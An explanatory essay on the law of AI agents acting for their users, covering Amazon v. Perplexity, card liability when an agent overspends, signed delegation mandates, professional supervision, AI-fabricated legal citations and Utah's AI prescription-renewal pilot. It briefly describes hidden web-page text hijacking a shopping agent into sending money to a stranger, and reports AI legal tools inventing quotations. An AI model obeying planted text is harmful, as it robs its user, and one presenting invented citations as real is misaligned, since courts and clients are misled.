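Providers can still face other claims even if they don't violate the CFAA. The data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public LinkedIn profiles probably didn't violate the CFAA, but the trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. According to Ropes & Gray, the case ended with a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent injunction. Wilson Sonsini lists other claims that the *Perplexity* decision left open, including trespass to chattels, which covers interference with someone's movable property, such as servers, and tortious interference, which would apply if a provider wrongfully induced customers to break their contracts with a store.

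Goldman thinks courts may eventually examine more closely what providers do to help their users. A provider that helps too much would become the legally relevant actor, but nobody yet knows how much help is too much. Until courts decide, a user can't be sure whether she or the provider would be held legally responsible for a forbidden visit.

### Should the platform have a veto?

Amazon argues that stores need to know who is visiting and should be able to turn visitors away. Its petition, quoted in MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026), calls AI agents "potentially destructive" and says website owners are best placed to guard against the agents' mistakes. A faulty agent could place thousands of wrong orders, and customers would probably complain to Amazon first. Amazon also compares agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should operate openly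 and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

Amazon also has commercial reasons. It earns money from advertising and product placement, as the guest post *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog points out, and software may ignore both. Amazon told reporters that agents bypass its personalized recommendations. Some customers value those recommendations, but others use an agent to avoid them.

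The civil-liberties groups that supported Perplexity were concerned more with the reach of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a criminal statute, than with shopping. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon. When it welcomed the ruling, EFF wrote that large companies too often use the CFAA to bully newcomers, and that even developers who only build tools for others worry about it. Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes a brief in which the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union warned that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage public-interest journalism and research. Reporters often need automated tools to study how a platform treats its users, and the platform may not want to be studied.

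Both arguments have merit, and they conflict less than they appear to in the lawsuit. The groups' strongest objection is that a company's refusal shouldn't define a crime. Amazon argues most persuasively that it should know when software is using its site, and a rule requiring agents to identify themselves would meet that need without any criminal penalty. But an agent that identifies itself is easy to block, so its provider has little reason to identify it voluntarily. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

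A veto matters most when the user can't go elsewhere. The physician can buy her printer from another shop, but she can't easily move her mortgage if her bank blocks her software. European Union and UK law limit banks' power to refuse. A customer can authorize a licensed payment company to start a transfer from her online account, and the bank must generally allow it, even if it has no contract with that company. Banks can be required to allow this partly because the payment company is regulated and must carry insurance or a similar guarantee. An unlicensed AI provider has no equivalent right to start transfers from her account.

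### A $900 charge on a $200 limit

Under contract law, the physician will usually owe the seller for the $900 printer her agent bought, despite her $200 cap. Her bank or card company might still have to refund her if the payment was "unauthorized", which US law defines differently for debit and credit cards.

Regulation E governs electronic transfers, including debit card payments, from consumers' bank accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. But if the consumer gave that person an "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of reaching the account, the transfer doesn't count as unauthorized unless the consumer had already told the bank that the person's transfers were no longer allowed.

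In the first case, she gives a human assistant her debit card and PIN and tells him to spend at most $200, but he spends $900. He had no actual authority to spend that much, but the exception applies because she gave him the card. The official commentary on Regulation E makes the consumer fully liable when a family member or coworker exceeds the authority she gave, so the bank owes her nothing.

For credit cards, the federal test is instead whether the person using the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", and again whether the cardholder benefited. The assistant probably had apparent authority, because she let him present himself as someone entitled to use the card. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a cardholder lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. An Alabama court held that this was not unauthorized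 use, even though the cardholder had asked American Express in writing not to let the account exceed $1,000.

The two rules therefore usually give the same answer, but they could differ if the seller knew about the $200 cap. The assistant would then lack apparent authority too, and the physician could argue that she was not liable under the credit card rule. The debit rule depends on whether she handed over the card, regardless of what the seller knew. Even with a credit card, she would be liable under the official commentary unless she had told the card company that the assistant could no longer use the card.

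The legal caps apply only to unauthorized payments:

| What happened | Her loss on a debit card | Her loss on a credit card |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant she gave the card to spends $900 instead of $200 | $900 | Probably $900 |
| He spends $900 after she has told the bank or card company to stop accepting his charges, and she gets no benefit | $0 | $0 |
| A thief steals the card and spends $900 before she notices, and she reports the theft within two business days of learning of it | At most $50 | At most $50 |
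| She knows about the theft but waits a week to report it, and the thief spends $900 on the sixth day | Up to $500 | At most $50 |

A debit cardholder can lose more if she doesn't report unauthorized transfers within 60 days after the bank sends the statement that shows them. Many banks and card networks voluntarily promise to cover all unauthorized charges, but they too must decide which charges count as unauthorized.

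### Is software a "person" with the card?

Regulation E defines a person as a natural person or an organization, so an AI agent isn't one. The exception for shared cards therefore doesn't apply if the physician gave her card only to the software. But that doesn't make the $900 payment unauthorized, because an unauthorized transfer must be initiated by a person other than the consumer. If the software is just her tool, she initiated the payment herself. If the provider initiated it, the exception applies because she gave the provider her card details. She pays in both cases, and keeping the printer would also weaken her claim because she would have benefited from the transfer.

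Her case is much better if an outsider hijacks the agent. Suppose hidden text on a web page makes it send $900 from her bank account to a stranger. She gets nothing in return, and she can argue that the stranger initiated the transfer by planting the text. Under the commentary, a transfer is also unauthorized when someone obtained the access device through fraud. The bank would reply that the stranger never had her card or password, and that her own software sent the money. It would compare her to people whom a swindler persuades to send money themselves, who get little protection under Regulation E. The bank has the burden of proving authorization, but the result is uncertain.

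Since the rule on shared cards depends on notice to the bank, disconnecting an agent in its app may not be enough. She should also tell the bank or cancel the card number the agent holds. Muse avoids part of the problem by paying through Link, a service from the payment company Stripe that creates a one-time card number and hides the real one. According to Meta, Muse also checks with the user before it buys anything. If she approves a $900 purchase when Muse asks, she has given actual authority for it and can no longer rely on the $200 limit she typed earlier.

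### A permission that others can check

The store and the bank usually can't see the physician's $200 limit, or even that she used an agent. Computer scientists and payment companies are trying to supply this information with signed records.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people log in to one site with an account from another. The design has three linked credentials. One identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and the third records the permissions the user has given the agent. A website can check all three before letting the agent act, and the user can revoke the permissions without changing her password.

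The records depend on digital signatures. The user's phone holds a secret key and uses it to sign the permission. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the permission since. A seller can therefore check the record without trusting the agent that delivers it.

Google and a group of partners applied this idea to shopping in September 2025 with the Agent Payments Protocol, which calls its signed records "mandates". In the version published then, a user who wants to approve the final purchase signs a mandate for a specific cart, with its items and price. If she won't be there to approve it, she signs her instructions and limits in advance, and the agent must find an offer that fits them. A separate mandate shows the card network and the bank that an AI agent took part. The following month, Visa announced a protocol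 that lets approved agents identify themselves to merchants. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments on how existing identity standards could apply to AI agents.

A record for the physician's printer might contain the following:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Principal | The physician, whose identity her bank has checked |
| Agent | Her shopping agent, with its identification number and its provider's name |
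| Task | Buy one new office printer that can scan |
| Limit | $200 in total, including tax and delivery |
| Valid | December 7, 2026, 9 a.m., to December 9, 2026, 9 a.m. |
| Passing on to another agent | Not allowed |
| Revocation | The seller must check an online list before charging the card |
| Signature | Made with the key on the physician's phone |

If the signature is valid, the record proves that someone using her key approved these terms and that the terms have not changed since. The online list shows whether she had canceled them by the time the seller checked. The record also gives the seller notice of the $200 limit and settles whether it includes delivery.

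The record can't prove that she was the one holding the phone, or that she read the terms before she signed. It also doesn't show that the agent chose well, because an agent steered to a poor $199 printer by a seller's hidden text would pass every check. The record gives her no new powers either. Signing one for a prescription would not let her share the credentials she uses to sign for controlled drugs, and Amazon could verify every line of the printer record and still refuse to admit the agent.

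The legal effect on the payment is also unsettled. Neither the debit rule nor the credit card rule mentions signed mandates, and setting a $200 limit differs from telling a bank that the agent may no longer pay. A card company could cite *Martin*, where a letter setting a limit didn't help the cardholder. But in 1978 a clerk would have had to remember that letter when the charges arrived, whereas a bank's software can check a $900 charge against the $200 limit before approving it. Regulators could reasonably require a bank that accepts these records to refund any charge above the limit.

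## Professional licenses and the limits of supervision

A physician can let her AI agent use her card because the money is hers to spend, but she can't lend it her medical license. The state issued the license after checking facts about her, such as her degree, exam results and years of supervised hospital work, and none of those facts carries over to whoever does the job for her. Language models have passed written exams for doctors and lawyers since 2023, which weakens the part of this argument that rests on testing. But a license also lets the state discipline its holder by taking away her career, and a program that passes the exam still has no career to lose. Under the provisions cited in Justia's *Texas Administrative Code*, the Texas Medical Board can revoke a physician's license for supervising others inadequately or for letting another person practice medicine under it.

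### Three designs of license

Professionals still hand over much of their work, and the kind of license they hold determines how much.

Some licenses, such as a driver's license or a therapist's license in Illinois, cover only what the holder does herself. The *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which the Illinois General Assembly passed in 2025, allows only licensed individuals to conduct therapy offered to the public. A therapist can hire an assistant to send out bills, but the assistant can't run a session while she is away unless he is also licensed.

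Other licenses let the holder direct unlicensed people. In Texas, a physician can have a trained but unlicensed assistant give injections in her office. Under the state's *Occupations Code*, the assistant isn't practicing medicine without a license unless he knows that the delegation was illegal. But according to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, the physician can't delegate work on braces and artificial limbs, because a separate licensing statute restricts who can do it.

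Organizations such as banks and pharmacies also hold licenses. England's Solicitors Regulation Authority approved a law firm built around AI in 2025, and the firm has since won in court, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026). Named solicitors are still responsible for what its software produces. This arrangement suits AI agents best, because a regulator can examine the software, staff and insurance before it lets the firm open. Technology companies mostly can't use it in the US, because nearly every state bars nonlawyers from owning a law firm.

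### What a supervisor must do

A Texas physician may delegate a medical act only to someone who is "qualified and properly trained" and can do it safely, and only if a reasonable and prudent physician could consider the delegation sound. The delegate can't tell the public that he is authorized to practice medicine. The physician "remains responsible" for what the delegate does.

The Texas rules are much more specific when a doctor lets a nurse or physician assistant prescribe. The two must sign an agreement that covers consultations, referrals and emergencies. The doctor must review some of the delegate's charts, and they must meet at least once a month and record their meetings. A doctor can have such agreements with at most seven full-time delegates, except in hospitals and in practices that serve patients with poor access to care.

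Lawyers work under looser rules. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of conduct that states adopt with changes, and Rule 5.3 covers help from nonlawyers. Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance* requires a supervising lawyer to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that a helper's conduct is compatible with her own professional duties, and requires partners to set up measures for the whole firm to the same end. The ABA's *Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance* (2022) holds a lawyer responsible for a helper's misconduct as if it were her own only if she ordered it, knowingly ratified it, or, as his supervisor or a manager of the firm, learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. A lawyer who supervised a paralegal carefully can therefore escape discipline for his mistake, though her client may still sue the firm.

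Together, these rules require a supervisor to select, instruct and review her helpers, and to be available when they need her. An AI agent is easy to instruct but harder to select. It has no diploma or former employer to check, so a supervising physician has to rely on the AI provider's tests or try the agent on old cases. Her availability helps only if the agent stops to ask when it should.

The difference in volume weakens review the most. Suppose the physician's AI agent answers 3,000 patient messages a month, and she reads 30 of the answers, chosen at random. If six of the 3,000 answers are dangerously wrong, she has about a 6% chance of seeing any of those six. Reading every answer would use up most of the time the agent saved, and reviewers miss errors even in what they read.

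Texas limits a physician to seven prescribing delegates, presumably because nobody can properly supervise fifty. The limit applies only to people, so one AI agent could do the work of a hundred nurses without counting toward it. A legislature that wanted the same protection would have to limit the number of decisions each licensee oversees.

### Software as a "person" or as equipment

The Texas statute lets a physician delegate to a "person", a word that almost certainly excludes software, since it may not even cover companies. In a 1984 opinion reproduced in Ezel's *Texas AG Opinion JM-173*, the state's attorney general noted that the Medical Practice Act defined a person as an individual unless a provision expressly covered partnerships, associations or corporations. The medical board could therefore require physicians to instruct only natural persons. It could also require physicians to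 know the delegate's training and skills.

The ABA's rule also refers to a "person", but the association has read it more broadly. In 2012 it changed the rule's title from nonlawyer "assistants" to nonlawyer "assistance", which fits outside services better. Its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024 applied the duty of supervision to generative AI.

If an AI agent isn't a person, the physician can argue that it is equipment and that she is practicing medicine herself. Under that argument, the delegation statute doesn't apply, so she needs no written agreement or monthly meeting, and she is fully responsible for the result. Doctors have used electrocardiogram machines this way for decades. The machine prints a suggested diagnosis, and a physician reads the tracing and decides whether the diagnosis is right.

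The argument fails when the physician doesn't review the agent's decision. Suppose a patient writes about chest pain, and the agent decides it can wait until Monday and tells him so. No licensed person has exercised medical judgment about him. The board could discipline the physician for poor care, but the ban on letting another "person" use her license fits this case badly, for the same reason that the delegation statute does. The board might instead accuse the agent's provider of practicing medicine without a license. Rather than depending on the word "person", a better test is whether the licensee made the professional decision, with enough time and information to have decided differently. The physician meets this test when she reads an electrocardiogram, but not when the agent answers the chest-pain message without her.

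### Lawyers who use AI agents

A US lawyer may let an AI agent draft almost anything, including contracts, client letters and entire briefs. Her main duties concern the work she sends out. In a federal civil case, a lawyer must sign every filing. By presenting it to the court, she certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her legal claims.

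A filing made through a lawyer's electronic account counts as signed if she authorized it and her name is in the signature block. An AI agent with her login could therefore file a brief she had never opened. If a court accepted her general instruction to the agent as authorization, she would have certified an inquiry that nobody made. If it didn't, the brief would be unsigned, and the court would have to strike it unless she promptly corrected the omission.

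The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) shows that editing an AI-written draft does little good if the lawyer doesn't check its sources. A court-appointed lawyer was appealing a drug offender's sentence. A member of his staff uploaded documents to CoCounsel, an AI program from the legal research service Westlaw, which wrote a first draft. The lawyer then worked on the draft for six hours. The file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results", made the judges suspicious. They found three quotations that didn't appear in the cited sources, and a claim that the court had reversed a sentence enhancement it had actually upheld. Every cited authority was real, so checking only that the cases existed would not have caught these errors.

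The lawyer had no disciplinary record in 40 years and promptly admitted everything. The court still removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. It found that his reliance on "staff" to supervise the software's work "fell short of his obligations as attorney of record", and cited Rule 5.3. A lawyer can't meet her duty to supervise an AI agent by delegating it to an unlicensed person. Using a reputable vendor doesn't excuse her either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found errors in 17% to 33% of answers from specialist legal tools. Those tests are now old, but the duty to check doesn't depend on the error rate. Florida has amended its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate.

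Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It held about 712 decisions from around the world in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026, it held 2,184, including 1,492 from US courts, according to the *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) from Vaquill, a legal software vendor. The US decisions concerning a lawyer's work numbered 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 up to that date. Judges and opponents are surely looking harder than they used to, and the figures don't measure what share of AI-assisted filings contain errors.

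Penalties have also grown. In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each for more than two dozen false citations and misstatements of fact. They had refused to tell the court whether they used AI. In June the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers from practicing before it for six months, mainly because they hadn't been candid. Unlicensed law graduates at their firm had written the arguments, and no lawyer had checked the citations. On November 24 the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four nonexistent cases and neglected other clients. When a judge asked for copies of the cases, she submitted 1,395 pages of case law that didn't include them, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

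Courts differ in how they treat lawyers who put their names on someone else's work. Lawyers from out of state often need local counsel to appear with them. In June a federal court in Mississippi fined two local lawyers $1,000 each and disqualified them from a case because they hadn't reviewed filings that others had written with AI. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which the judge found that all three lawyers had broken the conduct rules but sanctioned only two. She spared local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute and had taken responsibility anyway.

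### People who represent themselves

A person without a lawyer needs no license to argue her own case in a US court. Federal law lets parties conduct their cases "personally or by counsel", and state laws on unlicensed practice make a similar exception. This liberty covers only her own case, so she can't use it to represent her neighbor. If her AI agent writes the brief and she signs it, she is responsible for it and certifies its contents much as a lawyer would. A judge can fine her or dismiss her case, but she has no license to lose, so the threat of professional discipline gives her no reason to check the brief.

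Many people now rely on software this way. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, Kalish (2026) cites two studies that flagged AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people without lawyers. People without lawyers also account for about 885, or well over half, of the US decisions in Charlotin's database.

People who consult an AI instead of a lawyer also lose some protection. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York held that attorney–client privilege didn't cover material a defendant had generated with an AI platform. Levenfeld Pearlstein's *AI in Legal Practice* (2026) explains that the defendant had entered information into a system that expressly disclaimed confidentiality. A lawyer who advised the same client using software on confidential terms would have a much better claim to privilege.

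The harder question is whether the company behind the software is practicing law. Nippon Life, an insurer, has asked a federal court in Chicago to rule that OpenAI was. The insurer says a woman settled a disability claim in January 2024 and later wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer told her she had signed away that right. She uploaded his messages to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and the answer was yes. She fired him and used ChatGPT to help produce more than 60 filings across two lawsuits, including one with an invented citation. Nippon Life wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. The case was still pending in October 2026.

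According to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026), OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practice law. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a helpful tool that widens access to justice, but argues that a system that predicts words can't have the knowledge or intent needed to induce a breach of contract. A tool can be very useful without intending anything, so these two positions are more compatible than Kalish thinks. The argument about intent is weak because Nippon Life sued OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and a company can have knowledge and intent. Nippon Life argues that OpenAI showed its intent through the way it trained the model.

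The *Perplexity* court treated the user as the one who visited Amazon. By that reasoning, the woman wrote her own briefs, which she was entitled to do. Older cases on legal software are less favorable to OpenAI. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that the seller of a bankruptcy website had practiced law without a license, because the program chose legal exemptions for its customers instead of only typing up their answers. In 1999 a federal court in Texas banned a program that produced legal documents, but the state legislature promptly exempted such software if it carries a clear notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice.

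Nippon Life also relies on a 19th-century Illinois statute written for unlicensed individuals. Kalish points out that a 1917 statute against corporations practicing law would fit OpenAI better, but the insurer didn't invoke it. A ruling for OpenAI might therefore leave the larger question open.

### Titles and tasks reserved for humans

Without waiting for the courts, four states passed laws in 2025 that let only humans use health-care titles or provide mental health care.

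| State | What the law forbids | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| California | AI systems that use titles or phrases implying that a licensed human is giving the care or advice | Health advice from AI without such claims |
| Oregon | Any "nonhuman entity" using a listed nursing title | Nursing-related software under another name |
| Illinois | AI therapy offered to the public; therapists who let AI make treatment decisions, counsel clients or detect their emotions | Scheduling, billing and notes; treatment plans that the therapist reviews and approves |
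| Nevada | AI systems programmed to give mental health care, or presented as able to; providers who use AI in caring directly for patients | Scheduling, billing and records; session notes that the provider checks for accuracy |

The California and Oregon laws protect professional titles, but neither prevents a company from offering the same advice under an honest label. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) lets health licensing boards act against companies that develop or deploy a system that uses forbidden terms, and each use is a separate violation. The Oregon Legislature (2025) expressly included an "agent powered by artificial intelligence" among the entities that can't call themselves nurses. Both laws have applied since January 1, 2026.

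Illinois and Nevada restrict the work AI can do in therapy, so a therapist in either state can no longer argue that a chatbot counseling her clients is merely her equipment. Illinois can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) sets a maximum of $15,000 for companies and subjects licensed providers to professional discipline. Nevada is also stricter with professionals because its law lacks the Illinois rule that lets a therapist approve a treatment plan drafted by AI. But Nevada's ban on products covers only systems "specifically programmed" to provide care. A general chatbot that people confide in may fall outside the ban, provided the company doesn't suggest that it can treat them.

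Critics reply that rules like these protect the people who already hold the licenses. The Reason Foundation argues in *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* that Nevada may be denying residents a safe and effective new treatment. The professions were involved in these laws. A health workers' union and the state medical association sponsored California's bill, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025). The lawmaker behind Oregon's bill is a nurse, and Jefferson Public Radio (2025) reported that nurses there were anxious about a $9-an-hour AI program that could do work for which they earn ten times as much. Nevada's association of social workers (NASW-NV) wrote in *AI regulation in Nevada* that it had "led the charge" for the Nevada law. Kalish describes an earlier version of the same conflict, when lawyers began to face competition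 from corporations in the late 1800s.

The social workers were self-interested sponsors, but their worry about products that offered "therapy" with no credentials or oversight is reasonable. The criticism has little force against the title laws, since a patient loses nothing when a program is no longer called a nurse. It is much stronger against Nevada's ban, which would apply even to a system that had outperformed human therapists in trials. Many people who would use such a system can't afford a therapist or find one nearby, so their realistic alternative is often no care at all. But cheap advice can also be bad, and other people may have to pay for it, as the Nippon Life dispute illustrates. A state could address both concerns by letting a company prove its product under supervision before selling it widely. Utah has tried something like this with an AI system that renews certain prescriptions,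 as Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* explains.

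## Prescribing medicine

In the United States, each state decides who may write prescriptions. Physicians can prescribe in every state, while nurse practitioners, physician assistants and dentists can prescribe within limits that vary by state. Under federal law, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a "practitioner licensed by law". States control the licensing but cannot waive this requirement.

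To prescribe controlled drugs, such as opioids, stimulants and many sedatives, a prescriber must also register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), and some states require a second state license. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *Renewal/Reinstatement Form* (2022) lists fees of $193 to renew a physician's medical license and another $78 for the controlled-substance license.

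The physician who told her AI agent to renew a blood-pressure prescription was renewing a drug that isn't a controlled substance. The agent can find the chart and fill in the drug, dose and pharmacy, as office staff have long done, and she can read the order and send it. She takes a bigger risk if the agent sends it alone, because the pharmacist then sees a licensed practitioner's name on an order that the practitioner never considered. Many clinics let nurses renew routine drugs under a protocol that a physician has approved, so it is normal for a physician not to review every renewal. But those nurses are licensed too, and they have to notice when the protocol doesn't fit the patient.

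### Signing for controlled drugs

The DEA's rules on electronic prescriptions are much stricter. Before a physician can sign a prescription for a controlled drug, an approved outside body must check her identity and issue her credentials. The credentials must combine two of three things: something she knows (such as a password), something she has (such as a device that generates codes), and something she is (such as a fingerprint). Two people at the practice must then grant her signing rights, so that no single employee can set up a fake prescriber.

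An assistant may enter the patient, drug and dose. The software then shows the physician the prescription, with a notice that completing the two-factor login counts as her legal signature and that only the practitioner named on the screen may complete it. She can sign several prescriptions at once only if they are for the same patient. She must keep the device used for the login in her sole possession, and may not share her password with "any other person" or let anyone else sign with her credentials. If she does, the DEA can suspend or revoke her registration.

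The login procedure itself enforces the ban on delegation. Most rules on personal acts depend on someone finding out afterwards that the wrong person acted, but here the prescription can't leave the clinic until someone presents the physician's own credentials.

The rules allow only the registered practitioner to sign, so a physician can't let her AI agent sign for her, even if giving it her password doesn't count as sharing the password with a "person". If the second factor is a device, it must be separate from the computer she is using, so an agent running on that computer can't supply it on its own. Her login doesn't prove, though, that she read what she approved.

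### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) observed that most prescriptions pharmacies fill are renewals, and that most renewals carry little risk. Doctronic, a company with an AI health chatbot and a telehealth service, proposed that its software handle some renewals in Utah. The state could agree because its legislature had created regulatory mitigation agreements, which let a company use AI "despite a law or rule that might impede or interfere" with that use (Utah Code, 2024).

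The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* gives Doctronic's software permission for 12 months to authorize prescription renewals with Utah pharmacists. Despite the title, this is the version the parties signed, on October 23 and 24, 2025. The state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to treat these authorizations as unlicensed practice as long as the company follows the terms. The promise covers only this company and this service, so it would not protect a Utah physician whose own AI agent sent renewals without her involvement.

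The state announced the program on January 6, 2026. A renewal works like this:

1. The patient opens a free account and proves her identity through an outside verification service.
2. She uploads a photo of her pill bottle or an old label, and the software matches the name and reads the drug and dose.
3. The software checks Surescripts, a national network that carries prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a Utah-licensed clinician takes over.
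4. The software asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and lab tests.
5. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines, then either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.
6. The pharmacy receives the renewal with a notice that it came from an AI system. A pharmacist with doubts can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

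The software can't start a new drug or change a dose. The patient can ask for a human at any point, and after a limited number of renewals she must see a clinician, in person or by video.

The fourth step depends on what the patient knows and remembers. Surescripts can show that a patient collected her tablets, but not that her kidneys have since begun to fail. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring access to each patient's full medical record, but recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free telehealth visit. This was partly because an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Those patients may gain the most from the service, but if it misses a problem, nobody else is likely to catch it.

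### The drugs and the phases

The original list had 192 drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary by the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello. The drugs include statins, antidepressants, birth control pills, inhalers and blood thinners. The list leaves out controlled drugs, injectables and short courses of antibiotics.

The state has since removed two drugs from the list, flecainide and butalbital. Flecainide treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones. Butalbital is a barbiturate sold mostly in headache tablets. Federal rules have long exempted many of those tablets from the controls that apply to butalbital alone, which may explain how it got onto a list that was supposed to contain no controlled drugs.

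In its memo, the office also says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, and therefore argues that full records would add little safety. It later proposes that patients on the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel have current lab results on file, and that patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. Both proposals are sensible, but they weaken the earlier argument because some drugs on the list evidently do need monitoring.

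Doctronic's software is supposed to earn its independence in three phases:

| Phase | What physicians review | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Originally the first 250 patients |
| 2 | Every renewal, after it goes out | The next 1,000 patients |
| 3 | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of cases passed to physicians | The rest of the pilot |

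The state later changed the first threshold. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now moves to phase 2 only after 250 prescriptions within that group, and only with the office's approval. Under the old rule, many easy blood-pressure renewals could have moved blood thinners into phase 2 with hardly any review of blood-thinner prescriptions. The new rule prevents this, but rarely requested drugs might never get enough cases to leave phase 1.

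It is unclear whether the pilot is still legally authorized. Its 12-month term ended on October 24, 2026. That day, the FAQ still listed Doctronic among the refill pilots but reported no extension, and described any continuation as a decision the office had yet to make. The agreement allows a single extension of up to a year, while the FAQ mentions up to two. The last confirmed phase is phase 1, though The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reported over the summer that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. If the agreement has lapsed, the ordinary ban on unlicensed practice applies to the software again.

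### The first five months

Before launch, the main evidence for Doctronic's software was its own staff's study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of the visits, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The study didn't test prescription renewals, where someone has already made the diagnosis and the question is whether anything has changed. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told reporters that Utah should have demanded data on refills first.

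In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the other 9%. They thought the software had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed on.

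A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. At these rates, the software would recommend 720 renewals per 1,000 requests, and the first physician would question about 65 of them. The second would find roughly 43 of those appropriate, leaving about 22 that neither physician was ready to approve. These 22 renewals wouldn't necessarily harm patients, since a missing lab result may well turn out normal. But by phase 3, most of them would reach the pharmacy without a physician having seen them.

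The 97% agreement rate is biased upward because only questioned renewals got a second review, which could raise the rate but never lower it. In a slide deck, *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah told its medical board that clinicians agreed with the software as often as with each other. Testing that claim properly would require a second physician to also review a sample of the renewals that the first one approved.

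The data have other limits. Fierce Healthcare called the sample small without giving a number. The pilot was still in phase 1, which was meant for the first 250 patients, so the total was probably in the low hundreds at most. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an outside evaluation. Doctronic's reviewers also judged each case on the information the software had gathered, so they could easily miss a question it had failed to ask.

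About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its software and its physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found some vulnerabilities, but the office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. These results are encouraging for a supervised tool but offer little support for removing the supervision.

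### Whose license is it?

A renewal can involve up to three physicians: the one who first prescribed the drug, the one who reviews the software's decision in phase 1, and the one whose name goes on the new prescription. The office calls the third, a supervising physician, the "medical prescriber of record". According to the FAQ, every prescription goes out under her license and National Provider Identifier, a number that pharmacies and insurers use to recognize a provider but that gives her no authority by itself. The office says the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched".

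Section 15(D) of the agreement is hard to square with that. In it, the Division of Professional Licensing agrees not to enforce the state's rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against certain providers who work for Doctronic. The clause protects a provider who relies on the software and takes part in a renewal "solely by being the named prescriber", as long as she doesn't deal directly with the patient or another provider. (The agreement misprints the section on physicians' unprofessional conduct as part of Title 59, Utah's tax code, but its link leads to the right place.)

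Suppose that in phase 3 the software renews a blood thinner for a man who has developed a bleeding ulcer, and he ends up in the hospital. The physician named on the prescription never opened his file. In an ordinary practice, a licensing board could discipline her for that, but under section 15(D) the Division has promised not to, because all she did was let the software use her name.

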